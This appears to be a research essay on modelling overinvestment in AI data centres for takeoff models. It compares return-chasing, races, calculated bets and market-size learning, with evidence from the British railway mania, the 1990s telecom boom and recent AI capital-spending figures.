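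From the June version onward, owners consume whatever is left after investment. A higher price therefore reduces their consumption, which raises the interest rate they require and eliminates the rational route out of the low state. Caballero also changed the numerical settings, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the consumption rule. But the claim that a boom needs mistaken investors clearly depends on where the money for construction comes from. If foreign lenders paid for part of it, for example, owners would not have to cut their consumption as much, and a rational boom might become possible again.

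In the July revision, the investors no longer extrapolate. They start with an optimistic estimate of an uncertain technology and learn that it was too high, which brings the story closer to a reasonable bet that failed. Their one remaining error is to price capital as if their current estimate will never change, even though they continually revise it.

### How far to trust the result

Caballero describes the figures as illustrative, not calibrated. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulates the July revision as a working paper, without peer review. The numbers can't be used to forecast an AI boom, and several of them are far from anything observed. Because owners pay for all investment out of their own income, capital cannot grow by more than 2.5% a year, and the price cannot rise more than about 7% above its steady-state level. The quickest crossing takes just over four years. The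 failed boom, with an h₀ of 1, lasts at least 16 years, because the wedge takes that long to fall to 0.29 points.

The low state is also easy to escape. If each unit of AI capital did 3.5% more work, AI would be worth buying even at the low state. The low and middle states would then disappear, and rational investors would keep investing until the economy reached the high state, without any bubble. Other settings could make the low state harder to escape, but in a takeoff model better algorithms keep raising how much work AI capital does. Overvaluation would then probably bring forward a transition that would have happened anyway.

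The model leaves out two of the causes of overshoot in the earlier calculations. It has no build lag, and extra AI capacity doesn't lower the return on capital until AI reaches its ceiling. The second omission works like an infinite price elasticity of demand, which would make the response strength *a* zero. Installing too many chips halfway through the boom therefore can't cause a glut.

These investors also don't really chase returns. The modeller chooses the initial wedge, and it only shrinks after that. In the July revision, the evidence that investors learn from doesn't depend on how much they build or on prices, so a large capital gain would not make them more optimistic. This is why the model produces one boom and one correction instead of repeated cycles.

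### Using it in a takeoff model

A modeller can keep Caballero's separation of price, investment and capacity and replace most of the rest. Investors' expected returns would set q, q would set orders, and orders would become capacity after a build lag. Rents would fall as capacity grew. The belief wedge could come from any of the simpler forecasting rules, so it would rise after good returns and turn negative after bad ones. This would allow a second boom.

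A price correction in such a model should reduce orders for new machines without removing those already installed. If the installed capacity earns enough at normal prices for owners to replace it as it wears out, a crash in share prices may slow growth for a while without reducing capacity. If it doesn't, capacity shrinks as fast as it wears out, and Caballero's rate of 5% a year is much too slow for chips. Owners who stopped replacing chips with a six-year life would lose half of their capacity in about four years. The model should track longer-lived buildings and power connections separately.

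## Testing the rule on railways and telecom

Under a return-chasing rule, orders rise after returns rise and fall after returns fall. Overbuilding alone doesn't show that investors followed this rule, because a subsidy, a fraud or a recession can also leave an industry with too much capacity. To test the rule on a past boom, a researcher needs dated figures for the returns investors could see, the orders they placed next, the build lag, the capacity that arrived, the later fall in its price or use, and the fall in investment.

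The timing of a bust is a harder test than the size of the boom. Any of the rules can reproduce a boom of any size if b is large enough, but investment under the same rule must also start falling in the right year. The researcher should choose the measure of return before testing the rule, because dividends, revenue and share prices often turn in different years, and one of them may fit by luck.

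### British railways, 1843 to 1850

Britain's first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830 and from 1835 paid its shareholders 9% to 10% a year. Government bonds then paid about 3%, and people thought 5% a good return on shares. Most other railways began paying dividends only in 1840. Campbell found in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) that the average dividend of the established railways rose from 4.4% of paid-in capital at the start of 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

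Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so historians have an unusually good record of orders. Promoters filed their plans by the end of November, and if Parliament approved a plan, it usually did so the following summer. The table draws on Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles opened | Revenue per mile in service | Investment | Investment as a share of GDP |
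|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 105 | £2,202 | £4.8m | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 104 | £2,328 | £5.0m | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 293 | £2,499 | £13.1m | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 595 | £2,470 | £30.0m | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 909 | £2,129 | £43.9m | 7.3% |
| 1848 | falling | 1,400 | £1,833 | £33.1m | 5.7% |
| 1849 | falling | 687 | £1,890 | £24.8m | 4.2% |
| 1850 | 8 | 589 | £1,918 | £13.1m | 2.5% |

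Promotion peaked in the autumn of 1845, authorisations in 1846, spending in 1847 and openings in 1848. The build lag was therefore about two years from authorisation and nearly three from the decision to promote a line. In 1846, Parliament authorised one and a half times as much track as was already in service, although companies never built some of it.

Spending fell much more slowly than orders. In 1850 Parliament authorised only 8 miles of railway, yet the companies spent as much as in 1845, because the lines they had started would earn money only if they were finished. By 1851 investment had fallen to £9.9 million, 77% below its peak.

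People kept using trains, and the ten largest railways increased their receipts by 44% between 1847 and 1850, but their track grew by 110%. Industry-wide revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856.

### Which return the railway investors chased

Dividends do not explain when railway authorisations fell. The lines that Parliament considered in 1847 came from plans filed by November 1846, when dividends were still rising. Investors who expected the latest dividend or its trend to continue would have ordered more track than before, but authorisations fell by 70%.

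But the published dividends were a poor guide to what track earned. In *The Railway Mania* (2012), Odlyzko describes how companies inflated them. Shareholders in a new branch received nothing until the whole branch opened, so a company with 250 miles in service might pay the profits from all 250 to the shareholders who had financed only 150. If every mile earned 3% of its cost, the reported return would be 5%.

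Revenue per mile is harder to inflate, and it fits better. It grew by 7% in 1845 and fell by 1% in 1846. Dividing revenue by the average mileage open during each year gives growth of 11% and then 3%, so the slowdown doesn't depend on lines that opened in December. A static rule would still have missed the turn, since revenue per mile was about as high in 1846 as in 1845, but a trend-following rule would have cut orders at the right time.

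Share prices also fit a trend-following rule. Campbell's index of established railways rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 in August 1845, fell 18% by the end of November, and stayed roughly level through 1846. Promoters filed their largest batch of plans at the end of the long rise and far fewer after a year without gains. Share prices are a better guide to orders for railways than for AI, because Victorian promoters raised the money for each new line by selling shares in it. Two of the three measures fit the rule and one doesn't, so the railway boom supports it moderately.

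The size of the boom is harder to explain. Investors hoped for 10%, 5 percentage points above the normal return on shares. If that hope accounted for all the track authorised in 1846, b would be about 30, compared with 2 in the earlier examples. That estimate is too high, because towns without a railway would have wanted one even at ordinary returns. But with a three-year lag, an elasticity of 1 and track that hardly wears out, overshoot begins at a b of about 2.5, so return-chasing would have been enough to cause it even if it explained only a tenth of the orders.

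### Ten per cent down

New railway companies sold their shares in instalments. A subscriber typically paid a 10% deposit and had to pay the rest when the company issued "calls" for construction money. Suppose someone puts down £5 on a £50 share, and the price of a fully paid share then rises from £50 to £55. The part-paid share is now worth £10, so a 10% rise has doubled the subscriber's money.

Promoters told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile. At that price, the 9,397 miles authorised from 1844 to 1847 would have cost £188 million, nearly a third of a year's GDP, but the deposits came to only £19 million. Campbell's *Deriving the railway mania* (2013) argues that these small deposits let companies start far more lines than investors could afford to finish, and that later calls for the rest of the money pushed share prices down.

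Railway subscribers still owed the calls on their shares after they had lost faith in their line, so spending in 1848 depended mostly on what people had believed in 1845. A modeller therefore has to represent the calls separately from the forecast.

### Experienced investors who were wrong

Odlyzko calls the boom a "collective hallucination". He argues that investors ignored trustworthy figures for years that showed there would not be enough traffic. Promoters promised revenue of £2,000 a mile and many investors seem to have hoped for £3,000, but the new lines mostly earned between £1,000 and £1,500. They also cost 50% to 100% more than planned.

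The East Anglian Railway was one of the worst cases. Its promoters expected to spend £764,400 on 87 miles and make a profit of £58,506 a year, a return of 7.7%. The company spent £1,247,382 on 68 miles, and in 1855 its revenue was half of what the promoters had forecast. If profit had stayed at the planned 63% of revenue, the return would have been 2.4%.

Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found few amateurs to blame in the subscriber lists that Parliament printed. Women and clergymen, the stock examples of naive investors, supplied 1.2% of the capital. Merchants supplied 31%, and gentlemen, officers and nobles another 34%. Railway directors and promoters did no better with their own investments than other experienced people, so they probably weren't exploiting everyone else.

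The lists are incomplete for the peak year, which matters most, because Parliament named only people who had subscribed at least £2,000, about a hundred times the average annual income. Subscribers could also sell their shares to less experienced people. Campbell and Turner make a strong case that experienced people supplied the initial capital, but their evidence is weaker on who held the shares when prices fell.

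The two accounts are compatible, because a merchant can be good at judging one line and still forget about the others. By the end of its 1845 session, Parliament had authorised 3,505 miles of railway in two years, more than all the track then open, and this information was public. Railway investors seem to have known about the competing lines but not lowered their forecasts enough, like the shipowners who anticipated only half of their rivals' response.

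Campbell's study of share prices suggests how sensible investors could have overinvested. Railways with high share prices relative to their dividends raised dividends faster than others over the next two years, but more slowly in the fourth and fifth. Once Campbell allowed for two years of actual dividend growth, railway shares were never significantly more expensive than other shares. Investors could apparently predict dividends about two years ahead, but their new lines took nearly three years to open.

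Campbell thinks the later fall in dividends was hard to predict, because newspapers first reported the Irish potato blight in September 1845 and the financial crisis of 1847 was worse than anyone could have expected. This is a fair defence of investors' failure to foresee the recession, but it is much less convincing for the extra track, which they were funding themselves.

### American telecom, 1996 to 2002

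The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local American phone markets to competition, and new companies rushed to build networks. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the start of the bust to 2000. Carbone's *Cutting the cord* (2006) reports that employment in the industry grew by 36% between January 1996 and March 2001. He attributes the growth mainly to regulation, the demand people expected from it, and new technology, and does not list past profits as a main cause.

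Many of the new carriers had few profits to extrapolate. Their investors relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which began as one carrier's marketing and was then repeated in government reports. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note that compiles figures from other sources, contrasts this with Odlyzko's measurements, which show traffic growing by 70% to 150% a year, or roughly doubling. Doubling every hundred days multiplies traffic by nearly 13 in one year and about 2,000 in three, compared with 8 in three years if traffic doubles annually.

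A carrier that built for one year's growth at the claimed rate had enough capacity for more than three and a half years at the measured rate. No one built on quite that scale. Investment in communications equipment rose from $62 billion in 1996 to more than $135 billion in 2000, after adjusting for inflation. But several companies made the same forecast, and each built for it. In Washington, where the mayor temporarily banned the digging, each company laid its fibre "next to what was put there last month", a telecom consultant told Gerena, who wrote about the industry for the Richmond Fed.

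Borrowed money paid for much of this. Telecom companies' share of new American high-yield bonds, which risky borrowers issue, rose from about 15% in 1997 to nearly half in 2000. Equipment makers also lent money to their own customers, and the sales they financed this way looked like demand to everyone else. Lucent alone committed $8.1 billion to such loans, and estimates for the whole industry run from $25 billion to $33 billion.

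By the early 2000s, companies had laid more than 80 million miles of fibre in the United States. Most of it probably went unused for years, though nobody knows the exact share or when the last of the surplus came into use. Prices for long-distance capacity fell by around 90% on some measures. The amount of unused fibre overstates how much money was wasted, because digging a trench costs about the same however many strands go into it, and a company can wait to buy the equipment needed to use them.

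The Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and fell by 78% over the next two and a half years. Telecom employment kept rising for a year after share prices peaked, much as railway spending had peaked two years after railway shares.

| | British railways | American telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Returns investors saw | Dividends up from 4.4% to 7.3%; shares up 72% | Few profits from new networks; rising share prices and a false figure for traffic growth |
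| Orders | 91 miles authorised in 1843, 4,538 in 1846 | Equipment investment up from $62 billion in 1996 to over $135 billion in 2000 |
| Build lag | About two years from authorisation, nearly three from promotion | No single figure; equipment investment peaked four years after the 1996 Act |
| Capacity delivered | From 2,148 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850 | More than 80 million miles of fibre by the early 2000s |
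| Fall in price or use | Revenue per mile down 27% from 1845 to 1848 | Prices down by around 90%; most fibre unlit for years |
| Fall in investment | Down 77% from 1847 to 1851 | Sharp fall from 2000 |

### Regulation, credit and fraud

Return-chasing explains the railway boom better than the telecom boom. Railway investors had seen real profits, the best-fitting rule predicts a turning point at about the right time, and railways took so long to build that investors could not see the results early. But part-paid shares made the boom much larger, and the crisis of 1847 deepened the fall.

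Investors following a rule based on past earnings would hardly have started the telecom boom. The 1996 Telecommunications Act created the opportunity, and investors then extrapolated a growth rate for traffic that nobody had measured. Modeling this requires a different equation, in which expected returns depend on reported demand, though one could still call it a trend-following rule with bad data. Modelers of AI takeoff could use such an equation to test what happens if investors extrapolate usage that AI companies themselves pay for or overstate.

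Credit makes the telecom bust hard to interpret. When lenders stopped financing the new carriers, those companies had to stop placing orders, regardless of the returns they expected. Return-chasing managers would have cut orders at about the same time because prices were falling. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare carriers that relied on new loans with carriers that had plenty of cash. If only the borrowers cut back, credit was probably the main cause.

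Fraud was more important in telecom than in railways. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, inflated its profits by disguising more than $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment, which gave rivals a false reason to build. Railway companies also produced misleading accounts, but profits fell sharply even on well-run lines. Odlyzko argues that the disappointing returns came from the expansion itself, which cost more and earned less than expected.

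### How often booms end badly

The railway and telecom booms are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often booms end that way. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) avoids this problem by choosing its cases before looking at their outcomes. It identifies 40 run-ups in American data from 1928 to 2012 in which an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the overall market by at least 100 percentage points.

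In 21 of the 40, shares fell by at least 40% at some point in the next two years. Crashes were more likely after larger run-ups. Industries crashed 20% of the time after beating the market by 50 points, 53% of the time after beating it by 100 points, and 80% of the time after beating it by 150 points. In data from other countries, crashes were also more common after large run-ups. The version published in 2019 keeps these conclusions.

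The other 19 did not crash in that time. American health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose over 65% a year for three more years. On average, investors who bought after a run-up did about as well as the market over the next two years. Even when prices did crash, they first rose another 30% on average, peaking after about six months.

Four of the run-ups are parts of the late-1990s technology boom, and several others are parts of the 1929 boom. Greenwood and colleagues allow for this in their statistics, but the percentages are still based on only a handful of separate booms.

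A share crash is also different from a bust in construction. Shares in the established British railways gained 72% in the 31 months before their peak, while those of other large companies gained 16%. The railways' gain would have fallen well short of the threshold for a run-up. Their shares then lost 57%, but over more than five years, so a two-year test might have missed the fall. One of the largest investment busts on record might therefore have counted as neither a run-up nor a crash.

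Anyone applying these odds to AI should also use an index for the whole industry. Sarkar and Wells note that Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, a far larger gain than any in the bands above. But the odds are for whole industries, so they don't apply to Nvidia, a single company that people study because it did so well.

There seems to be no comparable study of investment busts. A researcher could build one by listing every industry in which a year's orders exceeded, say, half of the installed capacity, then counting how often investment later fell by half. The list would have to come from old trade statistics, because histories of manias leave out some booms. For example, Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022) describes a little-known British boom that added about as much track as the famous one.

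### The railway boom that paid

The British railway boom of the 1830s would belong on that list. It was wildly speculative and about half as large as the next railway boom, with investment reaching 2% of GDP in 1839. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but investors who held on did well. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) therefore presents the boom as a counterexample to the usual story about manias.

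Investment still fell by 56% between 1839 and 1843 as companies finished their lines and the economy went into a depression. That was a bust by the definition used for AI here, but the track was worth building, and dividends rose for years afterwards. Counting only falls in investment would put this boom in the same category as the 1840s boom, so the count should also include what the capacity eventually earned.

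The success of the 1830s railways made the next boom worse. Critics had warned that the railways would fail, and one pamphleteer, Richard Cort, had claimed that companies were faking their profits. The critics were wrong, so a few years later investors had good reason to discount the same warnings. Muth's argument that investors learn from experience assumes that they learn the right lesson. Here they probably learned to keep buying when prices fell.

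### Chips don't wait

AI companies' customers already pay billions of dollars a quarter, whereas telecom investors relied on traffic that had not arrived. Demand for AI is therefore less likely to be an outright illusion, but railway revenue was also real, and still rising, when investors ordered too much track. *The Capex Cycle* treats the use of company cash to fund AI as the main safeguard against a repeat of 2000. That argument was stronger in June 2026 than after the third quarter, when the largest builders spent more than the cash their operations generated. Chip makers also invest in AI developers that buy their chips, much as Lucent lent to its customers.

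The most important difference is how long the equipment lasts. Victorian track and 1990s fibre remained useful for decades, and a company can make old fibre carry more data by replacing the equipment at each end. Chip makers release a better generation about every two years, and an old chip can't be upgraded this way. The table assumes that a fixed share of the remaining equipment wears out each year, that nobody replaces it, and that demand doesn't grow. The 30-year life for track and fibre is illustrative.

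| Equipment | Assumed life | Share left after ten years | Time to work off a doubling of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track or fibre | 30 years | 71% | 20 years |
| Chips, longer estimate | 6 years | 16% | 4 years |
| Chips, shorter estimate | 3 years | 2% | Under 2 years |

A glut of chips would therefore clear much sooner than a glut of track and leave far less behind. Railway revenue per mile took eight years to recover from its low in 1848, and most of the track was still there by then. On the longer estimate, an owner of idle chips would have less than a quarter of them left after eight years, and those would be competing with machines several generations newer.

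Buildings and power connections are more like track, since a later owner could fill them with new chips.

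## Separating return-chasing from races and calculated bets

Investors who extrapolate from good years build too much, but firms can also overbuild without making any forecasting mistake. They may be competing for the same customers, or making a sensible bet on a breakthrough that does not arrive. Sometimes firms can only learn how large a market is by building more than it needs. A modeller who fits a return-chasing rule to orders that had one of these other causes will probably predict the wrong turning point next time.

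How to prevent a bust also depends on what causes the overinvestment. A public list of everyone's ship orders would help shipowners who forget about their rivals. Firms in a race already watch their rivals closely, and such a list might lead them to build faster.

### A race for a few winning places

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper, models the AI boom as a contest. Firms commit capital to win one of a few dominant positions, and the winners take most of the revenue. Each firm overcommits because part of its hoped-for gain would come from its rivals, whose losses it doesn't bear.

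A much simpler contest with invented numbers illustrates this. Three firms share an industry's total payoff in proportion to what each has invested. The first dollar anyone invests returns $3 over its life. Each further dollar returns a little less, down to $1 when total investment reaches $2 trillion and nothing at $3 trillion. Each dollar a firm spends includes a normal return to whoever provided it.

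| Total investment | Total payoff | Surplus | One more dollar adds to the industry's payoff | One more dollar adds to the payoff of the firm spending it | Surplus if payoffs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0tn | $2.5tn | $1.5tn | $2.00 | $2.33 | $0.25tn |
| $2.0tn | $4.0tn | $2.0tn | $1.00 | $1.67 | $0 |
| $2.5tn | $4.4tn | $1.9tn | $0.50 | $1.33 | −$0.3tn |
| $3.0tn | $4.5tn | $1.5tn | $0 | $1.00 | −$0.75tn |

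The industry as a whole should stop at $2 trillion. But at that point another dollar still brings the firm that spends it $1.67, of which 67 cents comes from its two rivals. All three therefore keep going until

$$\frac{1}{n}V'(X)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\frac{V(X)}{X}=1$$

where n is the number of firms, X is total investment, V is the total payoff and V′ is what the last dollar added to it. With three firms this happens at $3 trillion, where the last dollar adds nothing to the industry's payoff. Two firms would stop at 1.33 times the efficient amount and five at 1.67 times.

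Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates the full model with company accounts and disclosed deals, and finds that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level under a conservative baseline. The invented numbers above were chosen to give the same ratio, so they are not evidence for it. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, probably because extra capacity then adds little to total revenue, so more of each firm's gain has to come from its rivals.

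A low elasticity also makes return-chasing investors overshoot more easily, so finding one would not help to tell the two mechanisms apart.

In the example, the firms invest 1.5 times the efficient amount and still earn $4.5 trillion on $3 trillion, well above a normal return. Capacity would earn less than a normal return only if total investment exceeded $4 trillion, so the 1.5 doesn't mean that investment is 50% above the level that earns a normal return. A race between well-informed firms can therefore waste a great deal of money without causing a glut, as long as AI earns what they expected.

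### Debt, circular stakes and fire sales

A race turns into a bust only if there is a disappointment, and the damage depends on how firms financed the race. Suppose an AI company owes its lenders $12 billion and its revenue falls short. It could sell chips to repay them, but the natural buyers are other AI companies with the same problem. If the chips fetch 40 cents on the dollar, the company has to sell $30 billion worth to raise $12 billion, and its sales push the price down further for everyone else. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the losses from such fire sales grow with debt, because AI hardware has few other uses.

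Circular stakes, such as a chip maker's shares in an AI developer that has committed to buying its chips, spread the losses to more firms. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment. In the model's network analysis, one firm's failure can spread through such links, especially when a few firms are at the centre of the network.

Firms also commit money early because a head start helps them win. This makes a bust more likely, since they spend more before learning how well the technology works. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* adds that shortages of power and chips may make this worse, as firms sign long contracts to secure future capacity. The report uses the same contest model to compare a case in which AI is as productive as firms expected with one in which it is half as productive and some of the financing unwinds. The sector's surplus shrinks as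 committed spending rises, and in the bad case it can turn negative. The last column of the table above shows the same effect.

BIS acknowledges that firms disclose little about the terms of these deals and that some may have pledged the same asset more than once. This weakens the calibration, because its estimates of contagion depend on those terms. The race argument depends only on a few firms competing for overlapping markets, so it is better supported than the 1.5 figure.

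A fire sale doesn't by itself reduce compute, since the new owner can go on running the chips.

### Reading a bet from the budget

In their working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume the opposite, that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle know what they are doing, and ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the companies' spending.

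The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their AI capital wears out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned $620 billion worth. In the model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by B, the companies want 620B billion dollars' worth. They close the gap in the first year, then replace wear for three more, so their total spending over the four years is

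$$620\,(B-0.75)+3\times0.25\times620\,B=620\,(1.75\,B-0.75)$$

Spending for 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, totals $2,452 billion. Solving for B gives about 2.7. A productivity boom of that size would raise the AI sector's output by 93% at first, and by a factor of about 2.7 once the companies had installed the extra capital. The required rate of return, which is unknown, cancels out of the calculation.

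B depends heavily on spending in 2027, for which no company had issued formal guidance when the paper appeared. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for that year, 44% of the four-year total. If the companies spent the same in 2027 as they planned for 2026, B would be 2.4, and if they spent half as much, it would be 2.0. Other adjustments raise B. In slides for the paper, Wachter and Wachter calculate that it would be between 3.4 and 5.0 if the companies did their catching up at the end of the period, as they seem to be doing.

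The method measures what managers appear to believe, and Wachter and Wachter are clear that the belief may be wrong. It can't test whether AI companies are overbuilding, because any spending, however foolish, implies some expected boom that would justify it. Applied to telecom carriers in 2000, the method would also have found a large expected boom.

They also consider whether a race could explain the spending by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The resulting values range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, and they conclude that the implied jump is high even for individual companies. This check is weaker than it looks because the formula is linear, so the five values must average 2.7 when weighted by 2022 spending, whatever the companies' motives. Oracle's 6.1 could mean that it expects AI to become six times as productive, or that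 it expects to take customers from Amazon.

### When the breakthrough doesn't come

Wachter and Wachter assume that another boom of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029, and again in 2030. They choose 50% because it is the most uncertain case. The companies have to decide what to build a year before they know whether a boom will arrive. If they could adjust their capital immediately, they would spend as follows, in billions of dollars.

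| Further booms | Probability | Spending in 2028 | Spending in 2029 | Yearly replacement after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1,715 | 741 | 441 |
| 2029 only | 25% | 1,715 | 5,758 | 1,186 |
| 2030 only | 25% | 1,715 | 741 | 1,186 |
| Both | 25% | 1,715 | 5,758 | 3,192 |

Nobody could spend $5.8 trillion on data centres in one year, and the paper's charts use a smoother version in which companies close a third of the gap each year. But the first row already contains a rational bust. In 2028 the companies build for a boom that has an even chance of happening, and when it doesn't happen, spending falls by 57%.

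The next year, the chance of a further boom drops to about 4% a year, so the companies want only $1,763 billion of capital. After wear, they still have $2,225 billion, which is 26% too much. They would order nothing, and the excess would take about ten months to wear out. Everyone in this scenario has correct beliefs about the odds, and the first productivity boom was real.

Things go much worse if the first boom was an illusion. At the model's settings, a dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year, 25 to cover wear and 15 for investors. If companies had built for a 2.7-fold boom that never happened, each dollar would bring in about 21 cents, a return of −4% after wear. Even with no new orders, the capital stock would take almost three and a half years to shrink back to the original $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter expect falling share prices, missed interest payments and perhaps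 bankruptcies in this case. But their model assumes that financing adjusts without friction, so it can't be used to predict which companies would fail or how quickly lenders would pull back.

### Finding the edge of the market

Joseph Zeira's *Informational Overshooting, Booms, and Crashes* (1999) and Barbarino and Jovanovic's *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (2007) explain crashes without a race or a technological bet. In both, nobody knows how large the market is. Firms expand as long as customers keep taking up the new capacity, so they learn the market's limit only when they have built too much.

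Suppose customers use all 100 units of existing capacity, and the chance that the market is larger than some size s is 100/s, so the market is as likely to be above 200 units as below. If capacity expands to 130 units, there is a 23% chance that it will exceed the market. If a data centre costs $100 million and will be worth $130 million if the market is large enough and $20 million if it isn't, its expected value is about $105 million, so it is worth building.

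If the expansion succeeds, firms know that the market is larger than 130, and their middle estimate rises from 200 to 260. If the next expansion, to 169, also succeeds, the estimate rises to 338. Their optimism grows with every good year, as it would under extrapolation, but each estimate is the best one available. The chance of four such expansions succeeding in a row is 35%, so most of these booms would end in a glut within four rounds.

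Barbarino and Jovanovic show that share prices can keep climbing until the crash, provided that the risk in adding one more unit falls as the market grows, as it does here, and that fast expansion is disproportionately expensive. They fit their model to the telecom industry.

Overshoot has a limit here, unlike in the return-chasing case. With steps of 30%, capacity can exceed the market by at most 30%, or by 69% if another 30% step is already under construction when the bad news arrives. A longer build lag therefore makes learning more expensive even for perfectly rational firms.

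This theory applies best to AI if the technology stops improving for a while. As long as each new generation of AI systems can do more kinds of work, the potential market keeps growing, and there may be enough demand for expansions that would otherwise have been too large.

### Predictions that differ

The four mechanisms disagree about what happens on average over many booms, about what firms respond to, and about what ends the boom.

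| | Return-chasing | Race | Calculated bet | Learning about market size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does high investment forecast low returns? | Yes | Yes, compared with a coordinated industry, but firms expect this | Not on average, since successes make up for failures | Not on average |
| Do forecast errors follow past returns? | Yes, forecasts are too high after good years | No | No | No, although forecasts rise after good years |
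| What do firms respond to? | Recent returns | Rivals' commitments | News about future productivity | Whether customers took up the last expansion |
| What triggers the fall? | Lower returns, or under a trend rule just slower growth | Weak revenue, especially if lenders withdraw | The breakthrough fails to arrive | New capacity stands empty |
| Would publishing all orders help? | Yes, if investors neglect rivals | Probably not | Very little | A little, since the market's size stays unknown |

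Forecast errors are the best test in the table. A rational learner and an extrapolator both become more optimistic after a good year, but only the extrapolator is predictably too optimistic. The shipping evidence fits extrapolation, since over several cycles owners paid the most for ships just before returns were worst. AI has not had a complete cycle, so the first two rows can't yet be tested for it.

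A single bust wouldn't show whether companies were chasing returns or making a calculated bet. If AI companies give a breakthrough a 50% chance and it doesn't come, their losses look the same as those of companies that got carried away. Wachter and Wachter run into this problem in their own model, in which companies think a second boom is more likely after the first. They note that this fits both correct statistical updating and the human tendency to overweight recent events.

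The trigger for a bust is weak evidence of what drove the investment. Aldasoro and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the boom's survival depends on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations, which is true under every column of the table. Disappointing revenue would frighten extrapolators, bankrupt indebted racers, discourage people betting on a breakthrough and lead learners to conclude that the market is full. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to check whether investment fell in proportion to the news.

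### What the companies have said and done

Companies' public explanations for AI spending are often consistent with several mechanisms at once. Wachter and Wachter quote a release in which Amazon attributed its 2026 budget of about $200 billion to "strong demand for our existing offerings and seminal opportunities", including AI, chips, robotics and satellites. A return-chaser would mention the strong demand, and an investor making a calculated bet would mention the opportunities. A company is unlikely to tell its shareholders that it is building because its rivals are, so its failure to mention rivals is weak evidence against a race.

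*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, goes further and argues that heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. If that were strictly true, companies would not react to changes in their rivals' budgets, and the third row of the table could not reveal the race.

Contracts seem to be better evidence of why a supplier invests than its own explanations, but a supplier that invests to fill orders may still be responding to someone else's optimism. AI developers pay for some of the computing they order with investors' money, and BIS points out that the suppliers are sometimes among those investors. Amazon's expected spending in 2027 rests partly on agreements to supply 2 gigawatts of computing to OpenAI and 5 gigawatts to Anthropic. Microsoft's signed leases that had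 not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter.

Spending plans mostly rose during 2026. Meta raised its range from $115–135 billion in January to $125–145 billion in April. Wachter and Wachter put the combined plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $690 billion, and Fitzgerald put them at $720–740 billion at the end of October. The increase is approximate because the two totals may treat Microsoft's fiscal year differently. AI revenue, rivals' budgets and AI capabilities were also rising, so these figures fit every column of the table.

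Microsoft's $5 billion trim to its spending plans could in principle serve as a natural experiment, since it was caused by late suppliers, not by demand. Rivals in a race might exploit it by ordering more, whereas return-chasers would respond only if it raised their own returns. But the trim was less than 1% of the four companies' combined plans, so any reaction would be impossible to distinguish from the effects of larger changes.

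The plans for 2027 will be a better test because they will show how companies responded to the weaker chip rents and flat OpenAI revenue reported in late 2026. Amazon and Alphabet announced their 2026 budgets in the first week of February, so the next ones are probably due in February 2027. If AI systems keep improving and rents stay above normal but revenue grows more slowly, investors who follow trends should cut their orders sharply, while racers and companies betting on a breakthrough should mostly keep investing as before.

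If one company dropped out because of its own debts, the others' response would be especially informative. In the three-firm contest, the two remaining firms would each invest a third more to win the customers it left behind, although total investment would fall by 11%. Extrapolators, by contrast, would not expand until they saw higher returns. If all the firms cut investment at once, the most likely cause would be lenders, who can stop a boom regardless of why firms wanted to build.

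Better data would help more than waiting. Researchers could ask managers what probabilities they assign to different levels of revenue and how much they would build if their largest rival halved its budget. Managers might not answer honestly in public, but board papers probably contain some of these numbers.

### Combining the mechanisms without counting twice

The real boom could easily have several causes, and a takeoff model can include more than one. But adding the published estimates together could count the same data centres more than once.

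Wachter and Wachter's factor of 2.7 already includes any racing, because their method treats all spending as a response to expected productivity. A modeller who multiplied it by Rungcharoenkitkul's racing factor of 1.5 would get 4.0, and would assign the five companies $2.5 trillion of capital when their spending supports only $1.7 trillion. If racing accounts for a factor of 1.5, it makes more sense to divide 2.7 by it, which leaves an expected productivity boom of 1.8. If AI then turns out to be only 1.5 times as productive, the remaining factor of 1.2 is excessive optimism.

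Even the division is right only if the companies weren't racing in 2022. If racing had already inflated their capital by 50% that year, the effect would cancel out of the comparison, and the expected boom would be 2.7 after all.

Wachter and Wachter suggest in their slides that the true productivity gain may be smaller than the one they infer because of a collective bubble, a wrong technological path or a coordination failure. A modeller should treat these as competing explanations for the same shortfall and divide it among them.

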